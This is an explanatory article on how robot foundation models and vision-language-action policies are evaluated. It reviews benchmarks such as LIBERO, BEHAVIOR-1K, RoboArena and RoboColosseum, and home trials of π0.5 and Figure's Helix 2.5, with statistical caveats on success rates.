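The Toyota results suggested that fine-tuning was necessary. Physical Intelligence tried to get specialist-level performance from one general model, π0.7, partly by training it on data that developers usually throw away.

Suppose half the recordings of laundry folding are neat and half are sloppy. If the only label is "fold the shirt", a policy that imitates them all learns a mixture:

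π(*a* | *o*) = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *P*(*m* | *o*) π(*a* | *o*, *m*)

Here *a* is an action chunk, *o* is what the robot observes, and *m* is the manner of folding. π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the policy chooses *a*, and *P*(*m* | *o*) is the share of recordings of similar situations that show *m*. If the label includes *m*, the network can learn neat and sloppy behaviour separately, and the user can ask only for neat folds. The sloppy recordings still add examples of crumpled shirts and missed grasps.

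In π0.7, *m* consists of the labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot is in use, the developers request a speed that only about 15% of recordings reached. For some difficult tasks, they also compare the model's predictions with and without the labels, and exaggerate the difference in the robot's movements.

Other parts of the prompt can describe the strategy by naming the next step, such as "open the fridge door", or by including pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image-generating model makes these pictures, which can show details that are hard to describe in words, such as how an arm should hold a door handle.

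Ai and colleagues tested the labels by sorting laundry recordings by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, each time with and without labels. Adding poorer recordings could make the model worse without labels, but models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell. This is good evidence for the method, at least for laundry, because the paired models differed only in their use of labels.

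### Matching the specialists

The company compared π0.7, a general model, with its π\*0.6 specialists, each trained on one task through reinforcement learning. The tasks were folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making a double espresso and assembling a cardboard box. Without fine-tuning, π0.7 had similar success rates to the specialists, and its throughput was higher on the button-up shirt and the boxes.

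However, π0.7's training data included attempts that the specialists had made during their own practice. When the developers left out all recordings of robots' own attempts, performance fell on all of these tasks, especially in throughput. The result shows that one network can take over several specialists' skills, which should make a general-purpose robot easier to build and maintain, but the specialists may still have to learn those skills through practice first.

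The company also compared π0.7 with specialist models on tasks such as peeling vegetables, making a peanut butter sandwich and replacing a bin bag. The general model scored close to all of them, but the scores measured task progress rather than success rates.

Across all their experiments, Ai and colleagues reported success rates that were often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and 60% to 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. These are good results for a single model, but a robot with a 60% success rate would fail in two of every five attempts.

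### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar arm

In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, large industrial arms with which its developer had collected no laundry data. The folding data came mostly from a smaller, lighter robot whose operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, the policy did more than copy the recorded movements. It approached the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

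For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced teleoperators. They averaged 375 hours of practice across its robots and knew the smaller robot well, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. The operators and the policy started with the same flat shirt on the table and had the same time limit and scoring.

| | Success rate | Task progress |
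|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |

The similarity is impressive, but the test was small. With about 30 attempts, the operators' true success rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 92%. The paper gives the total as 30 attempts, but no whole number of successes out of 30 makes 80.6%, which would match 25 out of 31.

The test also compares the robot with people making their first attempts to control a clumsy machine, who would probably improve with practice. Someone folding a shirt by hand would almost never fail. The test is better evidence that skills can transfer between robots than that the robot is ready to work in a laundry. This transfer could still be valuable, because companies could collect demonstrations on cheap, light arms and use the data to train heavy industrial arms.

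### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the system's VLA can control a full humanoid, whereas the company's earlier models controlled only the upper body. In one example, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid walks to a table, picks up a watering can and carries it to a bin on a low shelf. The VLA can also tie knots and seal a zip bag with a five-fingered hand. A separate reasoning model plans jobs that last several minutes and checks the robot's progress.

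A smaller version runs on the robot itself and builds on methods from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). Developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. That would make the model easy to try on new hardware, but these figures do not measure how well the robot works afterwards.

Parada gives no success rates for these tasks and acknowledges that the robots still need to become faster and more precise. The announcement is therefore useful evidence of the range of tasks the model can do but very weak evidence of its reliability. Kadam and Parsa list the two Gemini 4 models that Google has since introduced for robots, Argon and the faster Hydrogen.

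### How the tester's choices change the score

Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had deliberately collected no demonstrations. The result depended heavily on how they gave the instructions.

| Instructions | What a person did during the attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One general command | Gave the command | Part of the task done after a few false starts |
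| Step-by-step coaching | Chose each step and when to give it | Much better performance |
| Steps from a model trained on coaching sessions | Gave the command | Roughly as good as with live coaching |

Testers could reach opposite conclusions about whether π0.7 can use an air fryer, depending on whether someone coached it. Live coaching also required a person to watch the robot throughout, which a dependable robot shouldn't need. The third arrangement is more promising because the robot worked without live coaching and the developers needed no new teleoperated data, but someone still had to coach it through the task several times beforehand.

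Testers can also raise a score by searching for a good wording. Suppose ten wordings all have a true success rate of 50%, and a tester tries each one ten times. On average, the highest-scoring wording will succeed in about 74% of its trials, just by luck. Some wordings really are better than others, so searching is reasonable, but the tester should then measure the chosen wording's success rate in fresh trials.

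It is also unclear how new the air-fryer task was. The company searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related public data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the public data, a robot arm opens an air-fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close in structure to the test. The company considers these recordings quite different from what its robot did, and argues that generalisation means recombining familiar pieces.

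The source of the skill matters little to someone who only wants to load an air fryer, but it matters more for predicting what the robot will do with an unfamiliar appliance. If π0.7 relied heavily on that one close example, its success with the air fryer is weaker evidence that it could use, say, a waffle iron. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they had too much data to always determine which tasks were truly new.

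Results also depend on how trials are scored. The company tested π0.7 in 14 scenarios in kitchens and bedrooms absent from the model's training data. Each scenario had three to six instructions, and the company reported the share of individual instructions that the robot followed correctly. If a robot follows 90% of instructions and its errors are independent, it completes a five-instruction scenario without error only about 59% of the time.

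The rule for ending a trial can change the measured success rate. At Toyota, Barreiros and colleagues were surprised that policies turned a mug right side up more often on real robots than in simulation, which is usually easier. Each simulated run ended at a fixed time, even if the robot was about to finish, while an evaluator decided when to stop the real runs. When the researchers cut off the real runs at the simulator's time limit, the success rate fell to a similarly low level.

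Testers can report all of these choices, and blinding can prevent some kinds of bias, but neither makes the chosen tasks representative of ordinary work. A company that tests its robot on shirts laid flat on a table learns little about how the robot would handle shirts tangled with socks in a basket, however many trials it runs.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a trial service that lets outside developers upload data, fine-tune the company's latest models and try them on their own robots and tasks.

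## Independent tests and shared benchmarks

Physical Intelligence's trial service lets customers test how well a model does their own tasks, but it doesn't produce public results that others can compare. A benchmark does, because anyone can apply its fixed set of tasks and scoring rules.

Fixed rules also prevent developers from choosing the tasks, instructions and time limits. In simulation, though, developers usually run their own models on tasks that outsiders designed, and they can practise for the test. Tests are stricter when outsiders also run the trials, without knowing which model is controlling the robot.

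### High scores on LIBERO

LIBERO is the most widely used benchmark for VLAs. A simulated robot arm does 40 tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Developers train a model on demonstrations of these tasks and typically test it 50 times on each, for a total of 2,000 trials.

*TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 97.6% on the LIBERO benchmark for a model with only 0.2 billion parameters. At least ten of the models in its comparison score between 96% and 98%, including π0.5 at 96.9%. With 2,000 trials each, two models at this level can differ by about one percentage point by chance, so LIBERO can no longer reliably rank them.

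The test also requires little understanding of language. When Xie and colleagues replaced the written instruction with a code for each task, their model still succeeded in 96.6% of trials. With no instruction, it succeeded in 68.5%. A model that had learned 40 routines and needed only a signal for which one to run could therefore do almost as well as one that understood the words.

### What happens when the test changes

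In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that high LIBERO scores mostly reflect memorisation. LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and surroundings as its training tasks, and only the starting positions differ slightly. They built a version that also changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the surroundings or the task itself, and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on it.

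Moving the objects or changing the task reduced success rates to nearly zero in most cases. π0.5 did best, succeeding 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two models never succeeded.

The robots' behaviour supports the claim of memorisation. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air. When they typed random letters as the instruction, it still picked up the dressing. It could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it failed when one instruction asked for both.

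*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of seven kinds of change on ten models. The table shows results for two of those models, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT (a faster variant of OpenVLA). The last column comes from *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained a version of a newer model, ABot-M0, on the original LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus without further training.

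| Condition | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Camera moved | 15.8% | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| Robot starts in a different pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60.8% |
| Instruction reworded | 61.0% | 81.5% | 83.9% |
| Lighting changed | 79.6% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Background changed | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Image noise added | 79.4% | 76.7% | 90.2% |
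| Objects moved or added | 70.4% | 77.1% | 79.1% |

The largest drops came from moving the camera and changing the robot's starting pose. This is a problem for mobile robots, which never stop in exactly the same place twice. Rewording the instruction did less damage, partly because the models made little use of it. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both in the scene, models still tended to reach for the soup.

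These results are partly due to LIBERO's training data. In the demonstrations, the object was always in nearly the same place and the scene often revealed the task, so training did little to teach the models to locate objects or follow instructions. The results don't prove that VLAs in general ignore images and instructions.

Newer models also do better. The ABot-M0 version succeeded in 80% of 10,030 altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its model on LIBERO-Plus and 85.7% for π0.5. The paper's model reached 96.2% when the robot started in a different pose, the change that had reduced π0 to 6.6%. Developers have had a year to design for this test, so some of the gain may not carry over to changes it doesn't cover. Even so, the worst weaknesses of 2025 look fixable, at least in simulation.

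### Why 89.4% and 12.4% are compatible

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of AI, cites simulation success rates of 89.4% on RLBench and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, which seem to contradict each other.

RLBench has 100 tasks for a robot arm fixed to a table, most of them short, such as opening a drawer. BEHAVIOR-1K covers 1,000 household activities in furnished homes and other settings. Its 2025 challenge used 50 of them, including cooking bacon, putting dishes away and boxing up books. The robot has to move between rooms or pieces of furniture, find the objects and use several skills over a period of minutes. The 12.4% figure counts only attempts in which the robot met every condition of the task.

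The two percentages therefore can't be compared directly. If a robot succeeded at each short step 89.4% of the time, and one failed step ruined the chore, it would complete a 19-step chore about 12% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the two benchmarks use different robots, models and training data, but it shows that 89.4% and 12.4% could reflect similar skill.

Neither figure predicts how well a robot would work in a real home. The 12.4% figure is more relevant to household robots because the tasks are closer to chores, but the simulator treats most objects as rigid and represents food and liquids crudely. A real kitchen could be harder for a policy, or easier if the policy had trained on real camera images.

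### Repeatability and unsafe events

BEHAVIOR-1K scores only the final state of the objects that the task names, so a household robot that puts every plate in the cupboard isn't penalised for breaking something else on the way. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what this scoring misses by re-running the top two entries from the 2025 challenge, Robot Learning Collective (RLC) and Comet, both based on π0.5.

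The researchers first tried to reproduce RLC's published results with the same trained model and random seeds. The scores often differed widely, by more than 27 percentage points on three tasks: storing food, assembling gift baskets and sorting household items. They suspect that the simulator renders light and shadow slightly differently in each run, and that the policy is sensitive to this.

That could happen even if the policy is not unusually sensitive. Each task had ten trials, and if a robot succeeds half the time, two sets of ten trials will typically differ by about 20 percentage points by chance. Whatever the cause, a published score for a single BEHAVIOR task is a poor predictor of how the robot will do next time.

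Eight roboticists also watched 500 recordings of RLC. Failed grasps were the most common problem, often because a book or other flat object had no edge to grip. The robot regularly did things in the wrong order, such as picking up an object in each hand before opening the cabinet. It sometimes mixed up chores, putting chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge.

To measure safety, Rasouli and colleagues changed the formula for partial credit. The challenge's ordinary score is the share of a task's *N* goals that hold at the end:

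*Q* = (1/*N*) Σ *g*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the robot achieved goal *i* and 0 if it didn't. The safer version multiplies each goal by two further terms:

*sQ* = (1/*N*) Σ *g*<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> *h*<sub>*i*</sub>

The term *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0 if the robot leaves an object such as a kettle or bottle tilted by more than 30 degrees, and *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0 if it drops or mishandles a delicate object. Suppose a robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It puts all three inside but drops the mixer on the way and leaves the door open. The ordinary score is 0.75, and the score with these terms is 0.50.

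On 20 tasks of moderate difficulty, the change lowered RLC's average only from 25.6% to 23.9%, and Comet's from 19.2% to 17.3%. These averages include partial credit, so they can't be compared with the 12.4% full-task success rate. Both policies averaged about 0.9 unsafe events per attempt, but many of these events happened on goals that the robot failed anyway, so there was no credit to lose. More capable robots could lose more points, because they would get further into each task and handle more objects.

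The study also tried a third score, which gives a robot credit for each nearby object, such as a table or chopping board, that it leaves undisturbed. This score is harder to interpret because a robot can earn credit without achieving any of a task's goals, as RLC did when it scored 39% for cooking cabbage. A count of dropped and damaged objects would be more useful to a buyer.

### Blind comparisons in RoboArena

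Testing on real robots avoids a simulator's simplifications, but laboratories struggle to recreate the same scene with the same lighting and camera angles. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing two policies at a time. Testers at seven universities, all using the same type of Franka arm, devised tasks with the objects they had. A central server picked two policies at random, and the tester ran one after the other from the same starting state without knowing which was which. The tester then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and chose the better one.

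A standard way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength *θ*:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ*<sub>A</sub> − *θ*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If policy A's strength exceeds policy B's by 1, testers should prefer A about 73% of the time. The researchers extended this model to account for each task's difficulty, since there is little evidence about which policy is better when both fail a very hard task.

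The RoboArena study made 612 blind comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the ranking, testers also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The blind comparisons reproduced the full ranking from these attempts better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good approximation. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the full ranking used the same tasks as the blind comparisons. The result still suggests that a small fixed set of tasks is a poor way to rank general-purpose policies.

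RoboArena was not fully independent of the developers whose policies it tested. Levine is one of its authors, and his company developed π0, the model on which some of those policies were based. Blinding and the spread of testers across universities do more to protect the results from bias than the authors' affiliations do.

A buyer also can't tell from a ranking whether the best policy is good enough. A policy that succeeds in 10% of trials will rank first if all the others succeed in 5%, but it will still fail nine times out of ten.

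### Seven models on a $1,050 test bench

*VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the scene as repeatable as possible. The setup has a $200 arm, the SO-101, inside a photographer's light box, and its parts cost about $1,050 in total. Testers place each object by matching a reference picture, as Toyota's testers do.

The researchers collected 50 demonstrations of each of ten tasks and trained seven models on all 500. π0.5, π0, SmolVLA and X-VLA were pretrained VLAs. The other three, ACT and two transformers that generate movements from noise, learned from these demonstrations alone.

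Each model attempted every task five times in a familiar setting. It also attempted eight of the tasks five times each in a changed setting, with new colours or shapes, or a different number of repetitions. The middle column below gives results from the familiar setting for those eight tasks only, so that the two settings can be compared.

| Model | Familiar, all ten tasks | Familiar, eight tasks | Changed, same eight tasks |
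|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 54% | 55% | 35% |
| π0 | 34% | 35% | 30% |
| SmolVLA | 26% | 25% | 30% |
| ACT | 18% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Diffusion transformer | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| X-VLA | 14% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Flow-matching transformer | 12% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

Five trials per task are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. π0.5 folded the towel in all five trials in the familiar setting, but a policy with a true success rate of 55% would do that about one time in twenty. The averages across tasks are more reliable, though π0.5's true average success rate in the familiar setting could be anywhere from about 40% to 68%. The bottom four models differ by at most three successes in 50 trials, which is too little to rank them reliably.

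Counting was the clearest weakness. In three of the changed tasks, the robot had to shake a pepper pot, lift a bowl or press a button a new number of times. The seven models succeeded in four of 105 attempts in total. Often the robot just kept shaking the pepper pot. This failure was predictable because most vision-language-action models use only current observations.

π0 and SmolVLA coped with new colours and shapes about as well as with familiar ones. π0.5 fell from 17 successes to 12 in 25 trials on the five tasks without counting, a difference that chance could easily produce.

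Huang and colleagues then had someone with no experience of the benchmark build a second copy elsewhere. They compared the two using four models and the tasks with the highest success rates. In the familiar setting, the average success rate was 49% on the original and 48% on the copy. In the changed setting, it was 55% on the original and 50% on the copy. The benchmark took 790 trials, including 160 on the copy.

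### RoboColosseum

The largest test of this kind combines blind comparisons with fixed tasks. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired full-time operators to run robots in offices, libraries, food courts, factories and other everyday places. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites. They tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

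None of the systems in these comparisons had been trained on the tasks they were given. The operators made up the tasks on the spot and rated their difficulty from 1 to 10. The systems completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4, and 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. No system completed more than 13% of attempts in any category of task, such as stacking objects or opening and closing them.

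For the fixed tasks, the researchers fine-tuned each VLA on 100 demonstrations per task and tested it on five tasks per robot, with 25 trials per task. The table shows the average success rates. YAM is a two-armed robot and G1 is a humanoid.

| Model | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
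| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

Fine-tuning evidently makes a large difference. On the YAM robot, π0.5 completed all 25 trials of three tasks, including sweeping with a dustpan and closing a microwave. But the developers had collected the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so these scores measure how well a model learns a specific job in one place.

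The results also varied greatly between robots. GR00T N1.7 came first on the SO-101 and last on YAM, where operators stopped its microwave trials for safety after nine attempts and counted the remaining trials as failures. Each robot had its own tasks, so the difference may be due to the tasks rather than the hardware. Either way, a buyer can't assume that the best model on one robot will be the best on another.

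Several of the researchers also helped build MolmoAct2, which had the highest estimated score among the VLAs in every category of the blind comparisons. For two of the robots, the models were trained on data from the MolmoAct2 project. Blinding the operators couldn't remove any advantage MolmoAct2 gained from that data.

### Do outside tests understate the best systems?

Robot companies can object that these tests use cheap arms, openly available models and little fine-tuning, and much of that objection is fair. π0.5 succeeded in 54% of familiar trials on VLA-REPLICA. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, it reached 77.6% on the same type of arm with twice as many demonstrations per task, and 93.6% on a better robot. The tasks also differed, so the arm and the extra data can't explain all of the difference, but a low score on one test bench is clearly not the best the model can do.

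π0.5 is also no longer Physical Intelligence's newest model, and none of the tests described here included π0.7, Helix or Gemini Robotics 2. They can't rule out that the best private systems are much more reliable.

Companies seldom submit their own systems to independent tests. Secrecy does not fully explain this, because Atreya and colleagues designed RoboArena so that a company can run its model on its own servers without sharing it. Adapting a model to someone else's robot also takes work, and a poor result would be public. Figure builds Helix for its own humanoids, so a test on a university's Franka arm would be a poor measure of its performance. A company's absence is therefore not evidence that its robot performs badly, but it leaves buyers with only the company's own figures.

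The three general-purpose models in RoboColosseum are private, and none exceeded the 13% ceiling. They were competitive with the VLAs, making more progress in 394 of 901 direct comparisons and less in 265. Because they are general-purpose, their results are weak evidence of what a private model trained specifically for robots could do.

Outside tests and company demonstrations differ most for humanoids. The five VLAs failed all 625 trials on the G1, including folding a towel and loading a washing machine, although they made some partial progress. By the 3/*n* rule, each model's 125 failures imply a true success rate below about 2.4% on those tasks. The difference could be due to the G1 itself, the small amount of training data or a real lead for private systems. Only a test of a private system under similar conditions could separate these explanations.

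## Tests in homes the robot has never seen

A household robot has to work in homes its developers have never visited. If it fails in one, the cause may be that the home is too unfamiliar or that the robot is unreliable everywhere. Developers call the difference between a robot's success rates in familiar and unfamiliar places the generalisation gap. A robot with no gap could still fail half the time in both kinds of place.

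### Dobb-E and OK-Robot

In 2023, researchers from New York University and Meta tested a system called Dobb-E in ten homes in and around New York City. A one-armed robot on wheels attempted 109 tasks, such as opening drawers, and had a success rate of 81%. Before the robot attempted each task, someone demonstrated it in that home for about five minutes, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy for about 15 minutes. The success rate is good for such quick learning, but it doesn't measure what the robot could do in a new home without that preparation.

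OK-Robot, presented in January 2024, needed no demonstrations. It combined existing networks for recognising objects and choosing grasps with separate navigation software. After someone scanned the rooms with a phone, the robot had to pick up a named object and drop it at a named place. It succeeded in 58.5% of trials across ten homes, and in about 82% where there was less clutter. Moving one object is a small part of most chores. If failures were independent, a robot with a 58.5% success rate per object would put away five in a row about 7% of the time.

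### How π0.5 improved with more training homes

Physical Intelligence designed π0.5 to do longer chores in new homes where no demonstrations had been recorded. The company had recorded about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots working in about 100 other homes. These recordings made up 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, web images and text, and labels that named the next step in a chore.

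For its most realistic test, Physical Intelligence took the robots to three homes that were absent from the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer, and the company averaged the scores from ten trials of each task in each home. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The company concluded that π0.5 succeeded consistently, but it scored progress rather than completion, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The sample was also small. Even if π0.5 did well in all three homes, it could still do badly in up to about 63% of similar homes, at 95% confidence.

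In a separate study, the company tested how the number of training homes affected performance, using mock kitchens and bedrooms where it could control the conditions. It trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version learned from the same number of distinct samples, so any improvement had to come from the variety of places rather than the volume of data. Average performance on four chores, including making a bed, generally rose with the number of locations.

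The researchers also trained a version on recordings from the test rooms. The version trained on data from 104 other locations did about as well. This is good news for a company that hopes to sell robots without first collecting data in every customer's home, but it also suggests that such data would not fix the remaining mistakes. Physical Intelligence acknowledged that π0.5 "often makes mistakes" in both its decisions and its movements.

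Data from a variety of homes was not enough by itself. Two versions trained only on data from the mobile robots did much worse, even though one of them had recordings from the test rooms. The company also removed one data source at a time and asked the robot to put away particular objects. The table shows how often it put them in the right place.

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
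|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without other robots' laboratory data | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data helped mainly with new kinds of object, probably because it had taught the model to recognise them by name. Performance fell most when training left out data from the stationary robots, arms that couldn't drive around a room but were light enough for the company to take to many more homes. The higher score for new objects in the first row is odd, but those objects may just have been easier to grasp.

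In November 2025, the company reported that π\*0.6 had folded 50 unfamiliar laundry items in a new home. This run was longer than any single π0.5 trial, but all 50 items came from one home, so it is weak evidence of how performance varies between homes. Even 50 successes in 50 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, ten times as many as in the π0.5 test. The company sent in its humanoid robot, Figure 03, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and counted only finished chores.

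The robot used each home's own sofas, beds and folding surfaces. Figure had set aside the toys, towels and bedding, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none appeared in the training data for the three tasks. 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, describes these preparations. Before each trial, people scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels in crumpled heaps or messed up the bed.

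Figure trained a separate policy for each of the three tasks on recordings from other places, then used the same three policies in all 30 homes. It did not use the trial results to choose among versions, a practice that could have inflated the success rate.

For comparison, Figure ran the same tests on policies trained on the same recordings but without pretraining. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that the evaluation was blind.

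| Task | Requirement | Time limit | Helix 2.5 | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
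| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure writes that the success rate without pretraining was 9%, but 35 successes in 420 trials is 8.3%. The difference between Helix 2.5's results on towels and beds could easily be due to chance, but tidying toys was clearly harder.

A person had to stay close enough to stop the robot, and any safety intervention ended the trial as a failure. But the robot could correct its own mistakes. In one video, it missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). That room took about a minute and a half. In another video, the robot folded four towels almost without error but took more than five minutes.

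Adcock also posted four hours of footage from the homes, far more than most robot companies release. It can't be the complete record at normal speed, because four hours spread over 420 trials is about 34 seconds per trial.

### How precise is the 56%?

For a success rate *p* measured in *n* independent trials, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 61%. But they were not independent, because each home hosted an average of 14 trials, and a low bed or a narrow gap beside it could make the robot fail repeatedly in the same bedroom.

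Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance, the quantity under the square root, by:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of trials per home, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same home. The correlation is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if the home determines every outcome.

| Correlation *ρ* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52% to 61% |
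| 0.1 | 49% to 64% |
| 0.2 | 47% to 65% |
| 1 | 39% to 74% |

*ρ* can't be calculated from the totals. According to 爱范儿, the robot succeeded at least once in every home, which rules out the extreme case in the last row. Performance could still have varied widely between homes, because a robot that succeeded only 20% of the time in a given home would have about a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 trials there.

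These intervals apply only to homes like the ones Figure rented. 极客公园, another Chinese technology site, wrote in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that the places in the video still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. 爱范儿 adds that rented homes may lack the Lego on the carpet and the charging cables between sofa cushions. The testers did make a mess, but family homes have messes that nobody arranged, so the true success rate there could well be lower.

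### What the pretraining contributed

The comparison with policies that had no pretraining is the strongest part of the trial. The two sets of policies had the same design, training settings and task recordings, and differed only in pretraining. The difference in successes, 237 against 35, is too large to be due to chance.

The pretraining data came from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of experience every second, according to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. None of the three test tasks made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, as 华尔街见闻 reports, but the model may still have learned from a great many examples of people doing these chores. At this rate, 1.9% of one day's contributions would be more than 900 hours before filtering.

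Random starting weights are also a weak baseline, because developers of robot foundation models seldom begin with them. The experiment shows that pretraining on Index is far better than no pretraining, but not whether Index is better than the web-trained vision-language model behind Helix 02. That comparison would require training both on the same task data.

Figure compared the two models on one of the chores, but it changed several things at once. Helix 02 was trained on recordings from the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 reached a comparable success rate with half as much task data, in homes that were new to it. This result may be as important as the 56% for a company that wants to add chores cheaply.

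Figure also measured how the amount of pretraining data affected action-prediction loss, which is the model's error when it predicts the next movements in recordings held back from training. It pretrained four models of the same size on one, two, four and eight units of Index data, then fine-tuned them all on the same task recordings. The loss fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. Before training the model with the most data, Figure predicted its loss from the other three, and the prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in loss across the four.

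The result is careful but narrow. Figure fitted the curve to three points and tested it on only one more, over an eightfold range of data, and didn't vary the size of the model. More importantly, the curve describes how well a model predicts recorded movements, and a small improvement in prediction could lead to many more finished chores or hardly any. There is a separate dispute about whether the curve can be extended to forecast reliability.

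Figure described the trial as first evidence that whole-body skills can transfer from human experience to new places, and said that general-purpose humanoids remain an unsolved problem.

### Sunday's folding tests

The startup Sunday, which makes a home robot called Memo, had reported a much higher success rate on a narrower task two months earlier. Its *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) also measures the generalisation gap directly. Sunday trained models with different amounts of pretraining, gave each the same further training in folding clothes, and tested them in familiar conditions and in unfamiliar ones, with new places, garments and starting arrangements. Each success rate comes from 50 trials.

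| Share of pretraining data used | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% | 82 points |
| 12% | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 25% | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| 50% | 100% | 96% | 4 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The top row shows why a success rate from a developer's own laboratory can be misleading. A model without pretraining folded clothes almost perfectly in the laboratory where it was trained, but failed in six out of seven trials elsewhere.

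Nearly all of the improvement came with the first 12% of the data. The later differences are too small to trust, because 96% and 100% differ by only two garments out of 50. In another experiment in the same post, a model pretrained on an eighth of the data succeeded 75.6% of the time rather than 90%, so the exact rates evidently depend on the set-up or the data sample.

Sunday measured both prediction loss and success rate, so its results also help in interpreting Figure's scaling curve. Within each of two series of models, the success rate rose as the loss fell. But one series used better data, and when a model from each series had the same loss of 0.0682, the one trained on better data succeeded 87.9% of the time and the other 64.1%. A lower loss is therefore a promising sign when the type of data stays the same, but it doesn't replace trials.

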